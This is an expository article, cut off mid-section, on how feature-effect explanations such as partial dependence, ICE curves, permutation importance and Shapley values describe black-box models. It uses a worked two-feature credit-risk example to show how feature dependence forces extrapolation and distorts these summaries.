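# Feature-Effect Explanations of Black-Box Models: What They Reveal and Where They Fail

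## What feature-effect explanations describe

A feature-effect explanation summarizes how the output of a trained machine-learning model depends on its inputs, which are called features. A lender's model, for example, might use income, existing debt and length of residence. Some explanations are curves that show how predictions rise or fall with one feature across a whole data set. Others are sets of numbers that divide a single prediction among the features.

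Analysts use these summaries when the model itself is hard to interpret. A linear regression needs little further explanation because each coefficient gives the change in output per unit of a feature. A neural network, or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, has no such coefficients. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, describe black boxes as models whose internal structure is at best partly compatible with human reasoning. In practice, for the methods discussed here, a black-box model is any trained model that someone studies only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

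### Why a lender wants a summary

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to predict default, and refuses applicants whose predicted risk is too high. In the United States, each refused applicant is entitled to the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, officially interprets this rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, even if nobody can see why a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, would predict creditworthiness. The notice need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

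A lender can easily find the reasons for a decision made with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the largest shortfalls. The CFPB accepts an average over all applicants or over those who only just passed, and this choice can change the explanation even though the model is fully transparent. For example, suppose an applicant has 10 points for debt and 20 for income. If all applicants average 25 and 30, the larger shortfall is in debt, but if those who only just passed average 15 and 28, comparing the applicant with them makes income the larger shortfall.

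A black-box model has no points to compare, so the lender needs a method that produces an equivalent. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned that a model's complexity did not excuse lenders from giving accurate reasons. It also said that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, as listed in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. But the consumer-law group NCLC (2025) pointed out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations, so lenders must still give reasons.

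Explanations matter to financial supervisors and banks as well as to refused applicants. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how financial regulators can handle AI, notes that supervisors are unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand, and that banks hesitate to deploy one. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of surveyed firms were using AI. Of those firms, 81% used some explanation method, most often a feature-importance ranking or Shapley values, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

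### Effect, attribution and importance

These methods describe three different things. A *feature effect* is how the model's output changes as a feature's value changes, usually drawn as a curve. An *attribution* is the amount of one prediction that is credited to a feature. *Importance* is a single number for how much the model relies on a feature over a data set.

An attribution can be mistaken for an effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from insurance supervisors, in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages show how the premium divides up, but not the effect a cleaner driving record would have on it. Importance leaves out even more. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that permutation importance, a widely used version, gives neither the direction nor the size of an effect.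 A feature that raises risk at both extremes and lowers it in the middle can rank first, but the ranking won't show that shape.

Summaries also differ in how many cases they cover. Global summaries describe the model's average behaviour over a data set, while local ones describe a single case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global summaries, while a customer disputing a credit decision needs a local one. This distinction is independent of the earlier one, since an effect curve can describe one applicant or the average of thousands.

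Most of the methods in use are fairly recent, though their roots are older. The dates here come from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023). Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001, the same year Breiman's work on random forests introduced permutation importance. Individual conditional expectation curves followed in 2015 and the local surrogate method LIME in 2016. Accumulated local effects first circulated in 2016 and were formally published in 2020. Shapley values date back to game theory in 1953. Štrumbelj and Kononenko adapted them to predictions in work usually dated to 2014, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP followed in 2017.

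### A model with two features

A very small example is enough to make most of these methods disagree. Let there be two features, X1 and X2, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let their correlation be 0.9. One might picture two measures of an applicant's debt, the amount declared on the form and the amount on the credit file, both rescaled. They usually agree closely. Now take two models that turn these features into a risk score:

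f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)²

g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2

Under g, risk rises with each measure of debt. Under f it does the same, and rises further when the two measures disagree.

The *joint distribution*, p(x1, x2), describes how often each pair of values occurs together. The *marginal distribution* of X2, p(x2), describes how X2 varies over the whole data set. The *conditional distribution*, p(x2 | x1), describes how X2 varies among cases where X1 has a given value. In the example, X2 centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 over all applicants, but among applicants with X1 = 2 it centres on 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44.

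That difference is *feature dependence*, which means that the value of one feature carries information about the other, so p(x2 | x1) ≠ p(x2). Correlation is the simplest case, but a feature and its square can be uncorrelated and still completely dependent. If features are independent, the joint distribution is the product of the marginals, p(x1, x2) = p(x1)p(x2). *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains that methods that rely on this factorisation can evaluate a model at implausible combinations of feature values when the features are correlated.

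Such a combination is an *off-distribution input*, meaning that p(x1, x2) is close to zero although x1 and x2 are each unremarkable. At the point (1, −1), for example, both values lie one standard deviation from the mean, but the features differ by 2 or more in fewer than one case in 100,000. A model still returns a number there, but it is an *extrapolation*, a prediction at a point where the training data did little to constrain the model.

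Two features *interact* when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other. Interaction is a property of the model, and people often confuse it with dependence, which is a property of the data. Herbinger and colleagues use Friedman and Popescu's definition, under which two features interact when E[(∂²f/∂x1∂x2)²] > 0. If a feature interacts with no other feature, the model is the sum of a function of that feature and a function of all the rest. The model g has this form, so it has no interaction even though its inputs are strongly dependent. The mixed derivative of f is −2 everywhere, so its features do interact. f changes with x1 at the rate 1 + 2(x1 − x2), which is 1 when the two measures agree, 3 when x1 is one unit higher than x2, and −1 when it is one unit lower, so an extra pound of declared debt can lower the score.

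On the data, the squared term accounts for only about 2% of the variance of f. The sum X1 + X2 has variance 2 + 2(0.9) = 3.8. The gap X1 − X2 is normal with mean zero and variance 2 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so its square has variance 2(0.2)² = 0.08. Because the sum and the gap are independent here, f has variance 3.8 + 0.08 = 3.88. If one adds the constant 0.2 to g, to match the average of the squared gap, g reproduces the other 98% of the variance. Away from the data, the two models give very different outputs. At (1, −1), f gives 4 and g gives 0, and at (2, −2), f gives 16 while g still gives 0.

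These results depend on the joint distribution of the features as well as the formula. If the features were independent, the sum would have variance 2 and the squared term variance 8, so the squared term, which was negligible before, would account for 80% of the model's variation.

### Three things a summary can be faithful to

Whether an explanation of f should mention the squared term depends on what the explanation is meant to describe, and there are at least three possibilities.

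It could be the fitted function everywhere, including at inputs that never occur. The squared term is then a large part of the truth about f, and an explanation that makes f look like g has missed it. It could be the fitted function on realistic inputs. In that case the squared term is a minor correction, and an explanation dominated by it would mislead anyone who wants to know how the model treats actual applicants. Or it could be the process that produced the data, in this case how debt relates to default. Neither formula settles that. Heiß and colleagues keep the fitted model separate from the true underlying function, E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with features x. A model may have learned a squared term that the true function lacks, or missed one that it has. (Even the true function describes only what goes with what. Whether paying off debt would prevent a default is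 a further, causal question.)

The first two candidates describe the model, but they also depend on the distribution of the features because they are averages. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, therefore write an explanation as a function of both the model and the feature distribution. Their example is a model that returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. With the first feature fixed at 1, the average prediction is the share of cases in which the second feature is positive. This average is 0.75 if the second feature is uniform between −1 and 3, but 0.25 if it is uniform between −3 and 1, even though the model is the same.

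Different users of a credit model want explanations of different targets. The American disclosure rule concerns the fitted function. If the model scored the age of the car, the lender must report that, whatever its real connection with repayment. A validator who wants to know how the model will treat next year's applicants cares mostly about its behavior on realistic inputs. An economist studying why people default wants to understand the process behind the defaults, and may have no interest in this particular model.

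Many disputes over explanation methods are about which target to explain. The best-known concerns Shapley values, a kind of attribution that requires predictions when only some features are known. One version fills in the unknown features from their marginal distribution, and the other from their conditional distribution given the known features. The standard objections are that the marginal version evaluates the model at impossible data points, and that the conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses because it correlates with one the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) reviews these objections and argues that the right choice depends on the application, with an example favoring each version.

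In the first test, Chen and colleagues trained a default model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much faster when the marginal version ranked the features. In the second, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response driven by 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional version recovered more of the 40. These results are convincing as illustrations, but the first test favours explanations faithful to the model because it measures changes in the model's output, while the second favours explanations faithful to the process that generated the data because it counts the planted genes recovered. Neither test could show that one version is better in general, and Chen and colleagues were more or less arguing that neither is.

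The phrase "true to the data" in their slogan is also ambiguous. It could mean true to the model on realistic inputs or true to the process behind the data, and these differ whenever the model is wrong about the world. Evaluating impossible points does little harm with the linear models they used, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere, but it does a good deal of harm with f.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the marginal and conditional approaches as a source of controversy. It lists papers by Aas and colleagues and by Frye and colleagues as examples of the marginal approach, whereas Chen and colleagues had listed work by the same two groups as conditional. A bank's validation team could understandably be confused when specialists classify the literature in opposite ways.

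The dispute matters most when features are dependent. When they are independent, the marginal and conditional distributions are the same, and combining ordinary values rarely produces a strange case. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested several methods by rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations, on 13 real data sets and 9 synthetic designs. Partial dependence curves did slightly better than SHAP when features were independent, but SHAP did better on real data with dependent features. Their test uses held-out cases from the same data, so it measures faithfulness to the model on realistic inputs. An explanation of f that left out the squared term would score about 98% by that standard.

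## Partial dependence and individual prediction curves

Partial dependence (PD) is the oldest of the effect curves in common use. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed it to help interpret boosted decision trees, but it works with any model that returns a number. PD is the model's average prediction when every case in the data is given the same value of one feature and the other features are left unchanged. Plotting this average for a range of values gives the curve.

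For a model with two features, the partial dependence on the first is

PD1(x) = E[f(x, X2)] = ∫ f(x, x2) p(x2) dx2

where X2 follows its marginal distribution, whatever x is. If there are more than two features, X2 stands for all the others together. Their dependence on one another then survives, and the average ignores only their dependence on the chosen feature.

Friedman reasoned that fixing the other features makes the model a function of the chosen feature alone, which is easy to plot. The shape of that function usually depends on the values at which the others are fixed. If it doesn't vary too much, the average shape is a useful summary.

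### Computing the curve

Nobody knows p(x2) exactly, so in practice the average runs over the rows of a data set:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature. Heiß and colleagues cite earlier advice to use quantiles instead of equally spaced values. Quantiles put more of the grid where the data are.
2. Take one grid value and overwrite the feature's whole column with it, keeping every other column as it was.
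3. Run the model on all the altered rows.
4. Average the predictions. This is the height of the curve at that grid value. Then go back to step 2 for the next one.

With G grid values and n rows, this takes G × n predictions per feature. Selbæk and Hammer used 25 grid values and 300 rows, or 7,500 predictions. With 100 grid values and 10,000 rows, it would take a million, so analysts often use a sample of the rows.

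For decision trees, *Greedy Function Approximation* gives a shortcut that needs only the tree and its stored row counts. A weight of 1 starts at the root. At a node that splits on the chosen feature, the weight follows the branch that matches the grid value. At any other node, it divides between the branches in proportion to the number of training rows that took each one. The PD value is the average of the leaf predictions, weighted by how much weight reaches each leaf.

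The shortcut is fast, but it doesn't always give the same curve as the four steps above. Suppose a tree splits first on whether x1 is positive and then, among the positive cases, on whether x2 is positive. With a correlation of 0.9, about 86% of the training rows at the lower node have a positive x2, so the shortcut gives that branch a weight of 0.86. Overwriting the column gives the branch a weight of 0.5, because half of all rows have a positive x2. So when features are dependent, two software packages can draw different PD curves for the same tree.

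### One curve per row

Step 4 discards the individual predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting them instead, with one curve for each row. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for row i is

ICE_i(x) = f(x, x2_i)

where x2_i is that row's own value of X2. The name is grander than the thing, which is just the model's output as one input varies. At the row's own value of X1 the curve passes through the model's actual prediction for that case. Every other point on it is hypothetical.

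Averaging the ICE curves at each x gives (1/n) Σ f(x, x2_i), which is exactly what step 4 computes, so PD is the average of the ICE curves. Here are three invented applicants, scored by f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)², the model from the running example:

| Applicant | Actual x1 | Actual x2 | f with x1 set to 0 | f with x1 set to 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
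| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average (PD) | | | 0.67 | 6.67 | 6 |

The actual values of x1 don't matter, because the procedure overwrites them. The average rises by 6, but A's curve rises five times as far as C's because the two features interact in f. Under g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, all three curves would be parallel and rise by 2, so any one applicant would be enough to find the shape. Heiß and colleagues prove more generally that if a feature has no interactions in the model, its PD curve, once centred to average zero, doesn't depend on the sample of rows.

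Over the whole population, X2 has mean 0 and variance 1, so for f

PD1(x) = x + E[X2] + x² − 2x·E[X2] + E[X2²] = x + x² + 1

This rises from 1 at x = 0 to 7 at x = 2. The PD curve for g is x, which rises by 2 over the same range. The calculation doesn't use the correlation of 0.9, so the curve for f would be the same if the two measures of debt were unrelated.

### What partial dependence gets right

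Ignoring the correlation is an advantage when the model is additive. If f(x1, x2) = h1(x1) + h2(x2), then

PD1(x) = h1(x) + E[h2(X2)]

and the last term is a constant. PD therefore recovers each component up to a vertical shift, however strongly the features depend on one another. Friedman chose the marginal average for this reason. The obvious alternative is to average the predictions for cases that really have X1 = x. Under g that average is 1.9x, because X2 averages 0.9x among those cases, and so x1 would get credit for most of the effect of x2. The PD curve has a slope of 1, which is the coefficient in the formula.

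Hooker and Mentch (2019), who criticize PD, prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the PD curve and every ICE curve are straight lines whose slope is the fitted coefficient, whether or not the features are correlated. They object to using PD when features are correlated and the model is flexible, and say that neither condition is enough to cause trouble alone.

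PD also works for a product, f(x1, x2) = h1(x1) · h2(x2). It recovers h1 up to a constant multiple unless h2 averages zero, in which case the curve is flat.

Real models are sometimes close to additive. Friedman predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from their answers to 13 other questions. Trees with two leaves split on a single feature, so a sum of them is additive. A model built this way had an error of 0.60 relative to the best constant guess, and larger trees only reduced it to 0.59. The PD plots of the additive model completely described it. But when Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry and the geology of the site, larger trees reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.46, and no set of one-feature plots could have fully described the larger-tree model.

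### The best additive summary

For a model with interactions, the sum of the PD curves is only an approximation. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, no other sum of one-feature functions comes closer to the model in mean squared error. They say the result was already known in substance and claim only some of its consequences as new.

The proof uses the *functional ANOVA decomposition*, which splits a model into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interaction terms. With two features,

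f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

and with more features there are terms for every pair, every triple and so on. This equation alone doesn't fix the terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that one can move effects between the main and interaction terms without changing any prediction. In the running example, one could say that the main effects are x1 and x2 and the interaction is (x1 − x2)². Or one could expand the square and say that the main effects are x1 + x1² and x2 + x2², and the interaction is −2x1x2. Both are correct as algebra, but they give very different accounts of what x1 does.

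Hoeffding settled the matter for independent features in 1948. Each main effect must average to zero, and each interaction must average to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the resulting formulas, which for two features are

f0 = E[f(X)]

f1(x1) = E[f(X) | X1 = x1] − f0, and likewise for f2

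f12(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − f0 − f1(x1) − f2(x2)

If the features in the running example were independent, Hoeffding's rule would give the expanded version, with f0 = 2, main effects x1 + x1² − 1 and x2 + x2² − 1, and interaction −2x1x2.

When features are independent, the marginal average equals the conditional one, so PD1(x) = E[f(X) | X1 = x]. Subtracting f0 from both sides gives the centred PD curve, c1, on the left and Hoeffding's main effect, f1, on the right, so c1 = f1. The same argument gives c2 = f2.

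Next, the interaction term is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. For any function a1(X1), we can compute E[f12(X1, X2) · a1(X1)] by holding X1 fixed and averaging over X2 first. The factor a1(X1) doesn't change, and f12 averages to zero, so the product averages to zero for every value of X1. The same argument works for functions of X2.

Finally, let a be any additive function, and write its error as

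f − a = (f0 + c1 + c2 − a) + f12

The bracket is additive, so it is uncorrelated with f12, and the cross term disappears when one squares and averages:

E[(f − a)²] = E[(f0 + c1 + c2 − a)²] + E[f12²]

The last term does not depend on a. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when a = f0 + c1 + c2, the average prediction plus the sum of the centred PD curves. The same argument holds for more than two features, with the sum of all the interaction terms in place of f12.

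The leftover error, E[f12²], therefore consists entirely of interaction. Selbæk and Hammer write R²_add for the share of the model's variance that the summed PD curves reproduce. In the running example with independent features, f has variance 10, of which each main effect contributes 3 and the interaction 4, so R²_add is 60%. No set of one-feature curves could reproduce the other 40%, so the gap is not a defect of PD. Selbæk and Hammer add that explaining a black box with such curves gives up the same information as fitting an additive model from the start. That seems right about the explanation, though the black box can still use its interactions to predict.

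R²_add is an average, so the error for a single case can be large. At (2, −2), for example, the summed curves give 8, while f gives 16. "Best" here means best in mean squared error. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared PD with three other kinds of additive explanation and found that the four differ in how they handle the non-additive part of a model.

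### Where the proof fails under dependence

With dependent features, the first step of the proof fails because PD1(x) and E[f(X) | X1 = x] are no longer equal. The second step also fails. When the correlation is 0.9, x1 and x2 are usually close, so −2x1x2 is close to −x1² − x2². One-feature functions can therefore mostly reproduce this term, which was pure interaction under independence. The term also nearly cancels the squares in the main effects, but the PD curves keep the squares and leave it out.

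In the running example, the centred PD curves plus the average prediction, which is now 0.2, add up to x1 + x2 + x1² + x2² − 1.8. This sum differs from f by 1.8 − 2x1x2. The mean square of that difference is 7.24, almost twice the variance of f (3.88).

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PD curve of x1 for f | x + x² + 1 | x + x² + 1 |
| Variance of f | 10 | 3.88 |
| Mean squared error of the summed PD curves | 4 | 7.24 |
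| R² of the summed PD curves | 0.60 | −0.87 |
| R² of the best additive function | 0.60 | 0.98 |

A negative R² means that predicting the average every time would be more accurate than using the curves. Selbæk and Hammer also report negative values on dependent data. Yet g plus a constant is an excellent additive summary of f on the same data.

The theorem also suggests a check for this problem. If the summed PD curves are already the best additive function, then rescaling each curve by a coefficient fitted to the model's predictions can't improve them. Selbæk and Hammer therefore treat an improvement on fresh data as a sign of dependence, though they note that noisy or badly scaled curves can also produce one. In the running example, the best coefficient is about 0.35 for both curves, and rescaling raises R² from −0.87 to 0.34. That is a clear warning, but the refitted curves are still a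 poor summary because rescaling a parabola can't turn it into a straight line.

A more thorough repair is to change the decomposition. In a 2007 paper on functions of dependent variables, Hooker objected that the usual diagnostics put too much weight on how a model behaves in regions of very low probability. The paper's generalised functional ANOVA weights errors by the joint distribution of the features. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features, but allows the main effects of different features to correlate with each other. With two features, the constant and main effects then add up to the best additive approximation on the actual data. For f at a correlation of 0.9, the main effect of x1 is x1 + 0.0055(x1² − 1). The squared term is almost zero, and the distribution of the data has reversed the choice between the two ways of splitting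 f.

The decomposition is hard to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls this an open problem, because closed formulas exist only for independent inputs, but describes an algorithm that estimates the terms with tree ensembles. Ferrere and colleagues reduce the task to estimating coefficients in an explicit set of functions, but leave open how fast the estimates converge. They also assume that the joint density stays above some positive minimum over the whole range of the features. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) similarly assumes that the joint density never falls below a fixed fraction of the product of the marginals. Either assumption excludes data in which some combinations of individually ordinary values never occur, which is where an alternative to PD would be most useful. (The correlated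 normals of the running example violate both assumptions, but with two features and a simple formula the calculation can be done by hand.) *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves a version under much milder conditions.

### What a reader of the plot would conclude

The PD plot of x1 for f is a parabola. It is lowest at −0.5, climbs by 6 between 0 and 2, and is as high at −2 as it is at 1. A reader who sees only this plot would naturally conclude that the model penalises declared debt more and more steeply, and also penalises people who declare very little. If the reader also saw the plot for g, they would probably think that the two models treat applicants quite differently.

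Most of this is wrong for actual applicants. Only about one applicant in 40 scores more than 1 higher under f than under g. Applicants who declare −2 have an average score of about −3.6 under f, while those who declare 0 average 0.2, yet the PD curve is higher at −2 than at 0.

Still, the parabola correctly describes what happens when an applicant with a credit file at 0 changes only the declared figure. Changing it from 0 to 2 would raise the score under f by exactly 6. If the applicant's debt really grew, so that both measures went from 0 to 2, the score would rise by 4. A reader who added the rises on the x1 and x2 plots would expect 12. The plot doesn't indicate which kind of change it describes. It also doesn't show that its height at x1 = 2 is an average over every credit file in the data, although nearly all applicants who really declare 2 have files between 1 and 2.7.

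## How dependent features force the model to extrapolate

About 84% of the credit files averaged into the partial dependence of f at x1 = 2 lie outside the usual range for applicants who actually declare 2. Because f is a formula, it still has a definite value for such combinations, but a model fitted to data must extrapolate to them.

Any method that overwrites or shuffles one column without regard to the others relies on predictions like these. In the best-known example, from Hooker and Mentch, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who left high school before they were born. Sometimes the altered row contradicts arithmetic. *Machine Learning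 for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) concerns models that analyze images of brief flashes of light in the sky. One feature is the logarithm of an image's total light divided by its width times its length, and those three quantities are also features. Shuffling only the first feature produces rows where the density doesn't match the light, width and length.

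### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles a column instead of overwriting it, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. For the first of two features it is

PI1 = E[L(Y, f(X1′, X2))] − E[L(Y, f(X1, X2))]

where L is a loss such as the squared error, and X1′ is a value of the first feature taken from a randomly chosen row. X1′ has the same marginal distribution as X1 but carries no information about the row it lands in. The method needs no retraining and works with any model, which largely explains its popularity.

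Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, designed permutation importance for random forests. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows, with a random subset of the features available at each split. Each resample leaves out some rows. Breiman shuffled a feature among the rows left out of each tree, ran them down that tree, and recorded the percentage increase in the forest's misclassification rate. One forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as one that used all 16.

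The paper that introduced the method has a second example, on diabetes, in which dependence between features made the scores hard to interpret. Variable 2 had the highest importance, followed by variable 8. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, whereas adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that a forest picks two identical features about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though neither adds anything once the other is in the model.

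Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model fit by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the expected importance of feature X1 per row is 2β²Var(X1), where β is the feature's coefficient. The formula does not include X1's correlation with other features. The factor of 2 appears because the original value and its replacement both vary.

### A simulation with a known answer

To see what happens with more flexible models, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula they knew. There were ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome was

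y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + noise

with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1). All the features were independent except x1 and x2, which they tied together with a Gaussian copula. This draws two correlated normal variables and converts each to a uniform one, here with a correlation of 0 or 0.9. They generated 2,000 rows, fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated the exercise many times.

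With a correlation of 0, all three models ranked the features correctly, with x1 to x5 tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions still ranked every feature correctly.

More data helped only to a degree. In a second version, x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important feature. When the correlation was weak, the overrating disappeared in larger samples. When it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew but stayed at 5 or above, even with 5,000 rows.

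The linear regressions had an advantage in this test because the true relationship was also linear, so a line fitted to the data would extrapolate correctly to regions without data. The networks' failure may also depend on the details of the fit. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with their own software. Their forests again overstated the importance of the two dependent features, but their networks assigned them about the same importance as in the independent case. Those networks predicted almost perfectly (R² of about 0.99), while the forests reached 0.85.

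Shuffling can also understate the importance of correlated features. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) cautions that this can happen because the model can get similar information from the feature that wasn't shuffled. Suppose the outcome is x1, x2 is nearly a copy, and the model has learned 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. The formula above then gives each feature a quarter of the importance that x1 would have if the model used it alone. Dividing reliance between near-copies can lower the scores, while extrapolation usually raises them, and the final score doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

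### Trees stretch and networks swing

A smaller experiment shows why random forests go wrong. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 rows in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise. x2 had no influence on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. On a plot of x1 against x2, the data lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling the values of one feature spreads the rows across the whole square, including the two corners that had no data.

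A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. Every rectangle must contain some rows, so the empty corner with high x1 and low x2 falls in a rectangle that extends from where the data are. In some trees, this rectangle extends down from the top right, so its rows have high x1 and the prediction is about right. In others, it extends across from the bottom left, where x1 is low, and the prediction is far too low.

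Suppose the true value at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.9, but only three-quarters of the trees predict 0.9 there and the rest predict 0.1. The forest then returns their average, 0.7. Shuffling x2 from 0.9 to 0.1 in a row with x1 = 0.9 therefore lowers the prediction by 0.2, which makes x2 appear to have an effect on the outcome that it doesn't have.

Trees split on x2 because it is a good stand-in for x1 in the data. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already identified this preference for correlated features during tree building, along with a further advantage that free shuffling gives those features. Extrapolation alone doesn't explain why both correlated features rose in importance in the ten-feature simulation, where both affected the outcome. Hooker and Mentch add that features that move together carry more signal as a pair, so the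 trees split more often on at least one of them.

A neural network fits a smooth surface that continues past the edge of the data in a direction that depends on details of the fit. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the same small experiment, the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. They suspect that the networks behave like a high-degree polynomial, which swings outside the range of its data.

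Such errors don't cancel in an importance score based on squared error, even though they go in different directions. If the prediction at a shuffled row has a random error with variance v, unrelated to the real change, the score rises by about v. Retraining the network many times and averaging the scores doesn't reduce this inflation.

Unlimited data would not necessarily fix the extrapolation problem. As data accumulate, a good learner approaches the true function where there are data, but shuffled rows may fall where there will never be any. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) therefore adds an assumption called support positivity to its analysis of free shuffling, which its analysis of conditional sampling doesn't need. This assumption ensures that a model that is optimal on the data is also optimal on the shuffled rows. It is violated when shuffling creates rows that the data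 would never contain, such as pregnant men.

### The running example

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the 2021 expansion of the earlier paper, separate two effects. The first is that freely shuffling a feature treats it as something that could change while the other features stay fixed. This happens even when the function is known exactly, and whether it makes sense depends on the application. The second arises when the function is an estimate, which adds errors away from the data. The running example isolates the first effect because f and g are known.

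Borgonovo and colleagues prove that when the outcome equals the model's output exactly and the loss is squared error, permutation importance is the mean squared change in the prediction. Shuffling x1 changes g by x1′ − x1, whose mean square is 2, which matches the formula for linear models.

For f the change is

(x1′ − x1) + (x1′ − x2)² − (x1 − x2)²

The first bracket again contributes 2. By symmetry it is uncorrelated with the rest, so the mean squares add. The gap between the two measures of debt has variance 0.2 on real rows and 2 on shuffled rows. The fourth power of a normal variable with mean zero and variance v averages 3v², which is 0.12 for the real gap and 12 for the shuffled one. The product of the two squared gaps averages 0.42, and subtracting twice that from the sum leaves 11.28. The importance of x1 in f is therefore 13.28, and 85% of it comes from the squared-gap term, which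 explains 2% of the variance of f on the data.

The rows responsible are easy to find. After shuffling, about a third of the applicants have a gap of more than 1.34, or three standard deviations of the gap in the original data, compared with about 3 in 1,000 before shuffling.

If we instead draw x1′ from p(x1 | x2), each applicant gets a declared debt that someone with the same credit file might have. Given x2, X1 has variance 0.19, so the difference between two such draws has variance 0.38, which is the score for g. For f, the squared gaps add only 0.16, giving a score of 0.54.

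| Treatment | Importance in f | Importance in g |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x1 freely | 13.28 | 2 |
| Redraw x1 from p(x1 \| x2) | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Drop x1 and retrain | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Shuffle x1 and x2 together | 7.76 | 7.60 |

The measured importance of x1 is more than six times as high in f as in g under free shuffling, and about 1.4 times as high under conditional redrawing. The second ratio is closer to the difference an applicant pool would experience between the two models.

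In the last row of the table, each applicant gets both values from another applicant, so the mean squared change is twice the variance of the predictions. If features are independent, no single column can score more than this. For f, shuffling x1 alone scores 13.28, compared with 7.76 for shuffling the pair, so changing one feature appears to matter more than replacing both. An importance above twice the variance is an easily computed sign that the score comes from off-distribution inputs, although a lower score does not rule them out.

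### Remedies and the questions they answer

Strobl and colleagues proposed the first conditional scheme for random forests. In each tree, the splits on the other features divide the rows into cells, and the procedure shuffles the chosen feature only within each cell. In the lending example, it would shuffle declared debts only among applicants with similar credit files. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that when there are many features, the cells must be large to contain enough rows, and shuffling within large cells brings back the extrapolation.

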